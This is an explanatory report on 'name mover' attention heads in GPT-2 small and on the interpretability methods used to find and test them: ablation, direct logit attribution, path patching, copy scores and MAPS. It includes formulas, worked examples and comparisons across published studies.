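# Mover heads: attention heads that copy an earlier token to a language model's output

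## What a mover head does, and the sentence task where it was found

Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" as the next word. A mover head is one of the attention heads that help produce this prediction. At the last word, "to", it attends to the earlier word "Mary", then adds to the model's running calculation a vector that raises the score of "Mary".

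In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found three such heads in GPT-2 small and called them name movers, because the words they copy in this task are names. The study belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out which algorithm a trained network's weights carry out. OpenAI released GPT-2 small in 2019, and it has 124 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The model is small enough that when Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, repeated the search for these heads and added several experiments, the whole set took about twenty minutes on an ordinary processor.

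### From text to scores

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. A common first name, together with the space before it, is usually one token. For each token, the model looks up a vector of 768 numbers and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that the model keeps at each position.

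Twelve layers follow, each with twelve attention heads and one MLP, a small feed-forward network that handles every position separately. Each head and MLP takes the current value of the stream as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because a vector that one layer adds stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another, so they must carry the name "Mary" from the second word of the sentence to the last. A head's label gives its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

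A head has four weight matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. In GPT-2 small, the stream's vector at position $j$ is a row of 768 numbers, $x_j$. At position $i$ the head multiplies $x_i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$, it multiplies $x_j$ by $W_K$ to get a key and by $W_V$ to get a value. Queries, keys and values have 64 numbers each. Each position's score is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by the square root of 64. A softmax exponentiates every score and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The head sums the values using these weights, multiplies the sum by $W_O$ to get 768 numbers, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

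The four matrices act only in pairs, so the whole computation fits in two formulas, given here in the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*:

$$a_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i\,W_{QK}\,x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\,x_j\,W_{OV}$$

Here $W_{QK} = W_Q W_K^{\top}$, $W_{OV} = W_V W_O$, and $d_h$ is 64. $W_{QK}$, or the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}$, or the OV circuit, determines what it writes once it attends there. Elhage and colleagues illustrate how separate the two are with a thought experiment on a one-layer model without MLPs. If you run the model once, save its attention patterns, and run it again with those patterns held fixed, the output scores on the second run are a linear function of the tokens.

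A mover head's QK circuit has to give "Mary" a high attention score when the query comes from "to", and its OV circuit has to turn the vector at "Mary" into one that raises the output score of "Mary". Elhage and colleagues found that most heads in their one-layer models devote a large part of their capacity to copying. The harder part of the Mary and John sentence is choosing between two names that a copying head could reproduce equally well. Since attention weights sum to one, another head can increase a mover head's attention to "Mary" just by lowering the attention score of "John".

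The model also normalises each vector $z$ before a head or an MLP takes it in, so the $x_j$ in the formulas is strictly the normalised vector. Layer normalisation computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(z) = \frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\odot\gamma + \beta$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's entries, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The model normalises once more after the last layer. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, with one column for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the vector at the final position into one score per token. These scores are the logits, and a softmax over them gives the probabilities of the next token.

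The vector at the final position is the sum of the original embedding and everything that heads and MLPs added there. Multiplying it by $W_U$ therefore splits each logit into one share per component, which shows how much a single head contributed to the score of "Mary". The scale factor $\sigma$ complicates this split because it depends on the whole sum. In *The Hydra Effect*, a study of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) hold $\sigma$ at its value from the unmodified run, which makes the logits linear in the components' outputs.

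### How one head influences another

Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so a head can depend only on heads in earlier layers. Those heads can affect it through its query, keys or values. A mover head at "to" computes its query from the residual stream at "to", so any earlier head that writes at that position can change the query and therefore the whole attention pattern. The keys and values come from the positions the mover head attends to. An earlier head that writes at "Mary" could change the key there, which alters how much attention "Mary" receives, or the value, which alters what the mover head copies.

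Elhage and colleagues call these Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. They distinguish V-composition from the other two because two heads linked this way behave much like a single head that moves information in two hops. Q- and K-composition allow attention patterns that no single head could compute from the tokens alone, and the IOI mechanism depends on them.

### Removing a head and measuring the loss

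Researchers test whether a head matters by ablating it (replacing its output during a run) and measuring how the prediction changes. The result depends on what they replace the output with.

Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, since later layers may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, and Wang and colleagues found that the method gave noisy results. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on some other prompt. As *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out, both remove only the information that varies across the reference prompts and keep what is constant. An experimenter can thus remove the information about which name a head is passing on but keep the information that it is passing on a name.

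Papers differ in how they use "resample". *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines resample ablation as using a prompt drawn independently of the original, and lists counterfactual ablation separately. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses "resample" for the matched, altered version of the same prompt. Zero ablation is also still in use, and the 2026 paper uses it for its main experiments, then repeats them with mean ablation as a check. A single resampled prompt can give an erratic result, and McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 of them.

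An ordinary ablation measures a head's total effect, the change in the logits after the consequences have run through all later layers. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps the output it had in the original run, so that only the head's own share of the logits moves. If $a$ is the head's original output at the final position and $\tilde a$ its replacement, the direct effect on the logit of token $t$ is

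$$\frac{(\tilde a - a)\cdot W_U[t]}{\sigma}$$

with the learned scaling $\gamma$ absorbed into $W_U$. Under zero ablation this is the head's share of the logit with the sign reversed.

Only components that write at the final position can have a direct effect. A head that writes at "John" can affect the output only through a later head that attends to that position. A head whose output at "to" only redirects a mover head may have almost no direct effect but a large total effect. The total effect can also be smaller than the direct effect, because later heads sometimes compensate for part of what is lost.

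### The indirect object task

Wang and colleagues called their task indirect object identification (IOI). In the example, "John" is the subject of the last clause and "Mary", who receives the drink, is the indirect object. The researchers chose this task because it uses natural English and can be solved with a short rule: of the two names, give the one that is not the subject of the last clause.

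They generated the sentences from 15 templates, filled at random from a list of 100 English first names and hand-made lists of 20 common places and objects. Some templates end in phrases like "gave a ring to", others in "gave it to" or "said to". Every inserted word is a single token, so positions line up across sentences with the same template. Each template comes in two orders, with the indirect object first ("Mary and John") or the subject first ("John and Mary"). Later work such as *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) mixes the two orders equally, so a model that always repeated the first name would be right only half the time.

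The rest of this report refers to four positions in the prompt. IO is the indirect object's name, here "Mary". S1 and S2 are the first and second mentions of the subject, "John". END is the last token of the prompt, "to", where the model makes its prediction.

Wang and colleagues built a second set of prompts from the same templates with three unrelated names, like "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice and no single answer is right. The averages for mean ablation come from these prompts. Averaging over the IOI prompts themselves would remove too little, because they all repeat a name and the average would still contain information about the repetition. Wang and colleagues also take each average within one template, because the same position may hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

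On 100,000 IOI prompts, GPT-2 small gives IO a higher logit than S in 99.3% of cases. The mean logit difference (IO minus S) is 3.56. A difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so 3.56 corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". The mean probability of IO is only 49%, and most of the rest goes to words other than the two names.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that OLMoE, a larger open model with about a billion active parameters, prefers IO to the subject on 99.6% of prompts but has IO as its top prediction on only 58.6%. On about 41% of prompts, some function word or punctuation mark outranks both names. The logit difference doesn't reflect this because it compares only the scores of the two names. A head that raises both scores equally leaves it unchanged, so it measures the choice between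 Mary and John but doesn't explain why the model expects a name at all.

The GPT-2 baseline has mostly held up. Munigety, using a smaller pool of names, measured a mean logit difference of 3.73 and a preference for IO on every prompt. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The price of knowing how a network computes*, report accuracies between 98.9% and 99.8% for GPT-2 small and five models of the same architecture trained from different random seeds. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, however, reports that GPT-2 prefers IO only 57% of the time and concludes that a model of this size does not solve the task. Three other measurements contradict that figure, so it is probably due to the paper's prompts or set-up.

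The task is easy for larger models. EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct reaches 99.9% with a logit difference of 5.26 in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026). Researchers still use the task to compare models. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) applies it to three sizes of GPT-2 and to LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5.

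### The circuit in outline

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a subset of the model's components that accounts for most of its performance on the task. The circuit contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Each head is included only at the positions where it acts, so the circuit covers 1.1% of all pairs of head and position. The researchers found it by working backwards from the logits towards the input with path patching, which measures the effect of one connection between components at a time.

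By layer 6, heads acting at S2 have registered that "John" already occurred, and where. Some attend from S2 straight back to S1. Others take a detour: a head in an early layer leaves information about "John" on the token after S1 ("went" in the example), and a later head at S2 finds it there. In layers 7 and 8, heads at END attend to S2, pick up this signal and write it into the stream at END, from which the name movers form their queries. The name movers in layers 9 and 10 therefore attend to "Mary" more than to either "John", and copy what they find. The circuit has seven classes of heads:

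| Class | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At S2, attend to S1 and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after S1, store information about S1 |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At S2, attend to the token after S1 and give the same signal by the longer route |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At END, attend to S2 and turn the name movers' queries away from the subject |
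| Name mover heads | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At END, attend to IO and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 10.7, 11.10 | At END, attend to IO and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until an experimenter ablates the name movers |

This list includes no MLPs because Wang and colleagues studied only the heads and left the MLPs in place. When they ablated the MLP in layer 0, the logit difference changed sign, while ablating any other single MLP had little effect. Ablating all the MLPs after layer 0 together lowers the logit difference to −1.1, which means the model gives "John" the higher logit. The 26 heads therefore depend on MLP processing that the circuit does not describe.

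## Finding the heads that write the answer

Any of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads could write something at END that favours "Mary". Researchers start the search for the heads that do at the logits, because the last step of the computation is nearly linear. Direct logit attribution calculates how much each head contributes to the logits in a single run. Path patching replaces a head's output with its output from a different prompt and measures how much the logits change.

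### Direct logit attribution

Let $h$ be the vector that a head adds to the residual stream at END. Its attribution for the choice between the two names is

$$\mathrm{DLA}(h) = \frac{h\cdot u}{\sigma}, \qquad u = W_U[\text{Mary}] - W_U[\text{John}]$$

with the learned scaling $\gamma$ again absorbed into $W_U$. A head with an attribution of 1 adds one unit to the logit difference. One forward pass gives the attributions of all 144 heads, and no second prompt is necessary.

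The formula divides by the $\sigma$ of the unmodified run. But if the head had written nothing, $\sigma$ would have been different, and the model would have rescaled everything else in the stream too. Write $r$ for the full vector at END after the last layer, and $\sigma'$ for the standard deviation once $h$ is gone. The true direct effect of the head is then

$$\frac{r\cdot u}{\sigma}-\frac{(r-h)\cdot u}{\sigma'} \;=\; \frac{h\cdot u}{\sigma} \;+\; (r-h)\cdot u\left(\frac{1}{\sigma}-\frac{1}{\sigma'}\right)$$

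The first term on the right is the attribution, and the second is the error from treating the normalisation as fixed. The error grows with the logit difference that the rest of the model produces. If the rest produces 3 and removing the head changes $\sigma$ by 2%, the attribution is off by about 0.06. That is a small error for a head that contributes 2, but it is larger than the entire contribution of a head that contributes 0.05.

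Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured this error on 1,000 passages of ordinary text. For the logit of the correct next token, the attributions of GPT-2 small's heads missed the true direct effect by 49% of its average size. They then replaced every normalisation in the model with a fixed scale and fine-tuned the model for 300 steps to compensate. The error in the resulting model was zero, as it must be when the scale is fixed. The 49% is an average over all heads, most of which probably do little for any given token, so the error may be much smaller for a head with a strong effect on the IOI task. Wang and colleagues left the final normalisation out of some of their dot products, and report that approximating it was complicated and gave similar results.

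Attribution can also credit a head with something that later heads remove. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in a four-layer model. Head 0.2 writes a vector to the stream, and six of the eight heads in layer 2 together write about 91% of it back with the opposite sign. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and attribution shows head 0.2 favouring "bottom" over "top". When the researchers fed head 0.2 unrelated text instead, its attribution stayed the same, so the head can't be using anything in the sentence to choose the word. The same swap greatly changed the attributions of four other heads that had also scored high.

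Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and adding patching experiments. The IOI prompts already have different correct answers. Their names are chosen at random, so "Mary" is right in some prompts and wrong in others, and the contribution of a head that always writes a little of "Mary" averages out to roughly zero.

Attribution is also less reliable for early heads. According to *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), it degrades with a component's distance from the unembedding. The name movers are in layers 9 and 10 of 12, so this is less of a concern for them.

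### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate what a head does to the logits itself from what it does through other heads. It takes two prompts from the same template: an IOI prompt and its counterpart with three unrelated names. To measure the direct effect of head 9.9 on the logits, the experimenter runs the model four times:

1. Run the model on the three-name prompt and store every head's output.
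2. Run it on the IOI prompt and store every head's output.
3. Run it on the IOI prompt again, but give 9.9 its output from the three-name prompt. Freeze all other heads at their outputs from step 2. The model recomputes the MLPs and the normalisation, so these do respond to the change. Save the value that reaches the target, here the residual stream at END after the last layer.
4. Run it on the IOI prompt once more, insert the saved value at the target, let everything after the target run normally, and read off the logit difference.

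When the target is the end of the residual stream, only the last normalisation and the unembedding come after it, so step 4 gives the same logits as step 3. Step 4 matters when the target is something earlier, such as the query of a later head, because the changed query then affects the rest of the model's computation.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route from head 9.9 that passes through one of them. The remaining routes follow the residual stream to the end, with or without passing through MLPs. "Direct" therefore has a slightly wider meaning here than in direct logit attribution, which leaves out anything an MLP does with the head's output. This wider meaning suits a study of the heads that treats the MLPs as background.

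Other papers use the name "path patching" for different procedures. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) describes a version that restores all downstream components, including MLPs, to their original values. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) freezes nothing, so its score for a pair of heads includes routes through components between them. The paper notes that a high score does not establish that the heads communicate directly. A path patching result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers froze.

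Wang and colleagues ran the procedure for every head at END and averaged the results over more than 200 pairs of prompts. Only a few heads in the last layers made much difference. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference sharply, so each of them normally pushes towards "Mary". Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so those two normally push the other way. This shows that the five heads write something that depends on the names and affects the choice between them. It doesn't show whether they copy the name they attend to, which the copy score tests separately.

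*MURANO* (2026), which presents a software tool for building and repeating interpretability experiments, found the same five heads by replacing each head's output at the last token with its output on an altered prompt. Heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 had the three strongest negative effects on the logit difference, and 10.7 and 11.10 had the two strongest positive ones. This was ordinary patching, which lets later heads respond to the change, so the ranking does not depend on freezing them.

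### Choosing the prompts, the metric and the cut-off

Patching can only find heads whose output differs between the two prompts, so its results depend on the comparison prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied this prompt on the IOI task. They ran GPT-2 small on an altered prompt, restored one head at a time to its output on the original prompt, and measured how much of the original behaviour came back. They counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. In some experiments they replaced S2 with the other name ("When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"). In others they replaced IO and S1 with random names and left S2 unchanged.

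| Names altered | Metric | Name movers found | Negative name movers found | S-inhibition heads found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | Logit difference | 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 | 3 of 4 |
| S2 | Probability of IO | 9.9 | 10.7 | 3 of 4 |
| IO and S1 | Logit difference | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 | none |
| IO and S1 | Probability of IO | 9.9 | none | none |

The mechanism explains the difference between the two sets. When only S2 changes, both names remain in the prompt, but the name movers attend to "John". Restoring an S-inhibition head turns several name movers back towards "Mary", while restoring one name mover brings back only that head's contribution. When IO and S1 change, "Mary" is no longer in the prompt, so a restored S-inhibition head can only steer attention to a position that holds some other name. Only a restored mover head can supply the vector for "Mary".

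Wang and colleagues used three-name prompts that change all the names, which reveals every head at END whose output depends on the names. Path patching then filters out the heads that affect the answer through other heads. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends narrow changes for a first search, because they help show what each component tracks, and wide changes for confirming a finished circuit.

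Some studies alter a prompt by adding random noise to a token's embedding instead of swapping words. This avoids the need for a matching prompt, but it can disturb the mechanism under study. On normal IOI prompts, the name movers give IO an average attention of 0.58. After Zhang and Nanda added noise at S2, the average was 0.26 for IO and 0.21 for S1. The noise also made head 0.10, which helps with the task, appear to hurt it. Swapping names kept the attention pattern intact but reversed the roles of the two names.

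The table also shows that probability can miss negative heads because it can't fall below zero. When Zhang and Nanda replaced S2, the model gave the original IO a probability of only 0.03. Restoring a head that works against "Mary" could therefore lower that probability by at most 0.03, and a head counted as found only if it lowered it by at least 0.027. Head 11.10 lowered it by 0.022 and went undetected. On three-name prompts, the starting probability is about 0.0005, and the metric finds neither negative head.

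Probability also distorts the size of an effect. As Heimersheim and Nanda point out, adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference avoids this problem, but it can rise either because the logit for "Mary" went up or because the logit for "John" went down. A patch that merely damages the model can lower the logit of whichever name was ahead and so look like a real effect. Checking the two logits separately as well addresses this.

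There is no agreed cut-off for how large a head's effect must be. The two-standard-deviation rule avoids judging a plot by eye, but a few very strong heads increase the standard deviation and can push weaker ones below the cut-off. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, kept the top 2% of heads at each stage of their search in GPT-2 medium, or about eight of its 384. This rule always selects the same number of heads, however many matter. For the backup heads, Wang and colleagues required an effect of more than 2% on the logit difference and called their selection arbitrary. With suitable prompts and the logit difference as the metric, the name movers stand out clearly enough that all of these rules would probably pick them, so the choice of rule matters more for weaker heads.

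### When the direct and total effects disagree

In this invented example, a head's direct effect is much larger than its total effect. Four parts of a model produce a logit difference of 3.5: a mover head A, a later head B that also favours "Mary", a later head N that works against "Mary", and everything else. The experimenter replaces A's output with one that favours neither name.

| Contribution to the logit difference (invented numbers) | Original run | A replaced, later heads frozen | A replaced, later heads respond |
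|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Head B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Head N | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Everything else | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| **Logit difference** | **3.5** | **1.5** | **3.2** |

Replacing A has a direct effect of −2.0 but a total effect of only −0.3, because B and N together offset 1.7 of the loss.

Something close to this happens in GPT-2 small. When Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. In *MURANO* it rose slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520, and the paper concludes that this test does not show the heads to be necessary. The same paper found strong effects for single heads. The difference may arise because a head's output on an altered prompt can push the model towards the wrong name, while an average output mostly just lacks the right one.

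The opposite case is a head that affects the output only through later heads. Suppose an earlier head Q writes nothing in the direction of either name but makes A attend to "Mary". Without Q, A copies "John" and its contribution falls from 2.0 to −1.0. Q then has a direct effect of zero and a total effect of −3.0. The S-inhibition heads work largely in this way, so a search for direct effects on the logits will miss them. Ordinary patching finds such a head but can't show which path its effect takes. Heimersheim and Nanda note that it gives the same results whether one component acts through a second, or acts directly while the second reads its output and boosts or cancels it. Path patching can distinguish these cases.

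Patching one head at a time can also miss a head whose effect depends on another. If either of two heads is enough to produce the answer, replacing one in a normal run changes nothing, because the other still produces it. Restoring either one in a run on an altered prompt brings the answer back, so patching in that direction finds both. If the model needs both heads, restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back, but replacing either one in a normal run breaks the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda compare the two arrangements to OR and AND gates, and for this reason warn against treating the two directions of patching as symmetric.

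*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows how much this matters on the IOI task by ranking GPT-2's heads on two measures. The pure indirect effect scores a head while the rest of the model is in its state on a three-name prompt, and the natural indirect effect does so while the rest is in its state on the IOI prompt. Head 9.9 ranks first on the pure measure and twelfth on the natural one. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers drop from ranks 4–12 on the pure measure to ranks 15–128 on the natural one, as expected if other heads make up for their loss. The pure measure, however, misses most of the heads that detect and pass on the repetition of a name, because no name repeats in the three-name prompts. Of the nine duplicate token, induction and previous token heads, only 5.5 ranks in the top 26 on the pure measure, while all nine do on the natural one.

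Patching several heads at once can expose heads that compensate for each other, but it measures only their combined effect. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers together in GPT-2 XL on a factual recall task, the peak effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects. They recommend patching single components first and moving to groups only if the single effects are small.

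Path patching solves part of this problem by freezing the other heads. They can't compensate for a change to 9.9, so the experimenter can measure its full contribution. But freezing also holds a backup head at the small output it has in a normal run, so the method can't show what that head would do without the name movers. To find backup heads, the experimenter has to ablate the name movers first and then repeat the search.

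*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends the method from one connection to any set of paths. The researcher names the paths that should matter, feeds an altered input to all the others, and checks whether the output stays the same. Passing this test shows that the chosen paths are sufficient, but not that they are the only ones involved. For example, if several identical heads decided an answer by majority vote, any majority of them would pass. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also warn that errors in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel in an average, such as the average logit difference Wang and colleagues used to judge their whole circuit. Similarly, a head that helps on half the prompts and hurts equally on the other half will have an average score of zero, so the spread of its effect across prompts is worth checking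 as well as the mean.

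## Testing whether a head copies what it attends to

Path patching shows that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 each push GPT-2 small towards "Mary", but a head can do this without copying. It could attend to "John" and lower that name's score, which also raises the logit difference. It could also pick up information about "Mary" that an earlier head left at another word. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found a small set of heads with a direct effect on the logits, but not all of these heads attended to the two names. A direct effect is therefore not enough to make a head a name mover, and the researchers ran three more tests on the heads in GPT-2 small.

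### Attention and output on the IOI sentences

The first test measures where the heads attend. From END, the three heads give IO an average attention weight of 0.59 across the IOI prompts. This rules out the possibility that they work by attending to "John", but it doesn't show what they write. The negative name movers also attend to IO, but they lower its score.

The second test compares attention with output. For each prompt, Wang and colleagues took the head's attention to a name $N$ and the dot product of the head's output $h$ with that name's column of the unembedding matrix. For the subject, they added up the attention to S1 and S2. From the formula for a head's output, the dot product is

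$$h\cdot W_U[N] \;=\; \sum_j a_j\,\big(x_j W_{OV}\cdot W_U[N]\big)$$

where $a_j$ is the attention from END to position $j$. If the head copies names, the bracket is large and positive at the position of $N$ and small elsewhere. The dot product should then rise in step with the attention to $N$. For the three name movers, the correlation was above 0.81 over 500 samples. Squaring 0.81 gives 0.66, so differences in attention account for about two thirds of the variation in what the heads write towards a name.

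This is better evidence of copying than the attention pattern alone, because a head that attended to "Mary" and wrote something unrelated would fail. But both tests use only IOI sentences and the heads' input vectors from a normal run. By layer 9, the vector at "Mary" contains whatever earlier layers have added to it, so the correlation can't show whether the head responds to the word itself or to those additions.

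### The copy score

The third test removes most of the context. Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name just after the first MLP, when only layer 0 had acted on it. They multiplied this vector by the head's OV matrix to get what the head would write if it put all its attention on that name, then applied the final normalisation and the unembedding to get logits. The copy score is the share of samples in which the name's logit is among the top five. Over 1,000 samples, all three name movers scored above 95%, while the average head scored below 20%.

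Starting the test after the first MLP, rather than from the raw embedding, makes its input closer to what later heads receive, because GPT-2 small relies heavily on this MLP for the task.

An invented model with two-number vectors and a vocabulary of three names shows how the calculation works. The vectors at the names after the first MLP are (1, 0) for "Mary", (0, 1) for "John" and (1, 1) for "Anna". The unembedding columns are (3, 0), (0, 3) and (2, 2) in the same order. Two heads have the OV matrices

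$$W_{OV}^{A}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{OV}^{B}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

If head A attends to "Mary", it multiplies (1, 0) by its matrix and writes the result, (3, 1). The logit of "Mary" is then 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 9, that of "John" is 3 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3, and that of "Anna" is 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 8. "Mary" has the highest logit, so this sample counts as a copy. The table leaves out the normalisation. It counts only the top token because a top five would include the whole vocabulary.

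| Name attended to | A writes | A's logits (Mary, John, Anna) | B writes | B's logits (Mary, John, Anna) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (3, 1) | **9**, 3, 8 | (1, 0) | **3**, 0, 2 |
| John | (1, 3) | 3, **9**, 8 | (1, 0) | **3**, 0, 2 |
| Anna | (4, 4) | 12, 12, **16** | (2, 0) | **6**, 0, 4 |
| **Copy score** | | **3 of 3** | | **1 of 3** |

When the answer is "Mary" and both heads attend to that name, head A adds 6 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", and head B adds 3. But B would add the same 3 if it attended to "John", because it writes "Mary" whatever it attends to.

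The score depends only on the order of the logits. If every number in A's matrix were a hundred times smaller, A would still score 3 of 3, but it would hardly affect the prediction. A high copy score therefore helps explain the model's answer only if the head also has a large direct effect.

A head that ranked GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens at random would put a given name in the top five about once in 10,000 tries. An average anywhere near 20% across heads is far above that, and could mean that most heads don't copy names at all while a sizeable minority copy them well.

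The test also assumes that what layers 1 to 8 add to the vector at "Mary" doesn't change the result. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) offers a way to measure such changes on ordinary text. The method compares a head's output with the output expected from its average attention between the same tokens, then splits the difference into a part due to unusual attention and a part due to context altering the vectors the head carries. The copy score leaves out both parts, so it should be used with the first two tests.

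These heads may not be specific to names. Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-2 small on sequences of 100 random tokens, with each sequence repeated once so that every next token in the second half could be predicted from the first half. Most of the name movers and backup name movers wrote in the direction of the correct next token. Random tokens are mostly not names, so at least some of these heads copy much more than names.

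### Reading a head's function from its weights

The copy score tests one function, and researchers had mainly used it on heads they already suspected of copying. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended the idea to every head in a model and to 20 functions. Their method, MAPS, needs only the model's weights.

For each head, MAPS computes a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

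$$M = E\,W_{OV}\,W_U$$

$E$ holds the token embeddings, which for most models Elhelo and Geva first pass through the first MLP. The row for token $s$, written $m_s$, lists how strongly the head would raise every other token if it attended fully to $s$. A relation $R$ is a list $\mathcal{D}_R$ of token pairs, such as (France, Paris) for "country to capital" or (Walt, Walt) for "name copying". The relation score is the share of pairs in which the second token is among the $k$ highest entries in the first token's row:

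$$\phi_R(M)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_R|}\sum_{(s,t)\in \mathcal{D}_R}\mathbb{1}\big[t\in \mathrm{top}_k(m_s)\big]$$

For name copying in GPT-2, the list has 132 names and $k$ is 1, which is stricter than Wang and colleagues' top five. But Elhelo and Geva set a much lower threshold for the label. They count a head as implementing a relation once its score reaches 15%, so a head that copies one name in six gets the same label as one that copies nearly all of them.

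To check that 15% isn't too low, they replaced the OV matrices with random ones that had the same mean and spread in each layer. In GPT-2 XL, five of the 1,200 random matrices passed for at least one relation, compared with 250 of the trained heads. In the five other models, no random matrix passed.

They also compared the scores with what the heads write when the model runs. The prompts were short phrases such as "This is a document about" followed by a name. For name copying in GPT-2 XL, the correlation was 0.97 when they forced each head to attend only to the name and 0.70 when the heads attended as usual. The weights thus predict what a head writes from a name better than what it writes in a given sentence.

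Their ablation experiment is harder to interpret. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts that ask it to repeat a name and set the 133 heads with the highest name-copying scores to zero at the last position. Accuracy fell from 76% to 0%. Removing the same number of random heads lowered it only to 65%, so the high-scoring heads matter as a group. But only 71 heads in GPT-2 XL pass the 15% threshold for name copying, so the experiment also removed many that fall below it. It also can't show that any single head matters.

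MAPS's design limits it to functions that can be written as pairs of single tokens. It also leaves out the heads' bias terms and doesn't use the QK matrix. Names that take several tokens seem to be less of a problem. For these, the correlation in GPT-2 XL was 0.93 with attention forced onto the name and 0.58 without.

### What the label "name mover" means

MAPS labels all three of GPT-2 small's name movers as name-copying heads, which agrees with the copy scores. It gives the same label to the mover heads that Merullo and colleagues found in GPT-2 medium, some of which copy colours in a task about coloured objects. Elhelo and Geva excluded five of the GPT-2 medium heads because they found no explanation of why the earlier paper had called them movers.

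The method also finds 21 other name-copying heads in GPT-2 small, which, with the three name movers, makes 24 of the model's 144 heads. Six of the 21 are among Wang and colleagues' backup name movers, and the other 15 had no mover role in the IOI circuit. When Elhelo and Geva forced these 15 to attend to a name, the heads' outputs had a correlation of 0.94 with the method's scores, so they seem able to copy names.

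Head 8.11 shows why such a head can go unnoticed. Based on its weights, it copies 88% of names. It copied only 23% when the prompt was "This is a document about" followed by a name, but 92% when the prompt gave two examples of a name repeated after an arrow. Its OV matrix is the same in both cases, but the head attends to different places. Many heads in GPT-2 small could copy "Mary" if they attended to it, and the three name movers differ because they do attend to it at END. Since high copy scores are common, identifying a name mover also requires the attention test and path patching.

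Elhelo and Geva also report that each name mover implements many other relations. Many mover heads in GPT-2 medium do too, mapping countries to their capitals or languages, or a year to the next one. This finding depends on the low threshold. For GPT-2, the country-to-capital list has 43 pairs and $k$ is 10, so a head counts as implementing the relation if it puts the right capital in its top ten for seven countries. That is much weaker than copying over 95% of names. It shows that the OV matrix contains these associations, but not that the model uses them to answer questions.

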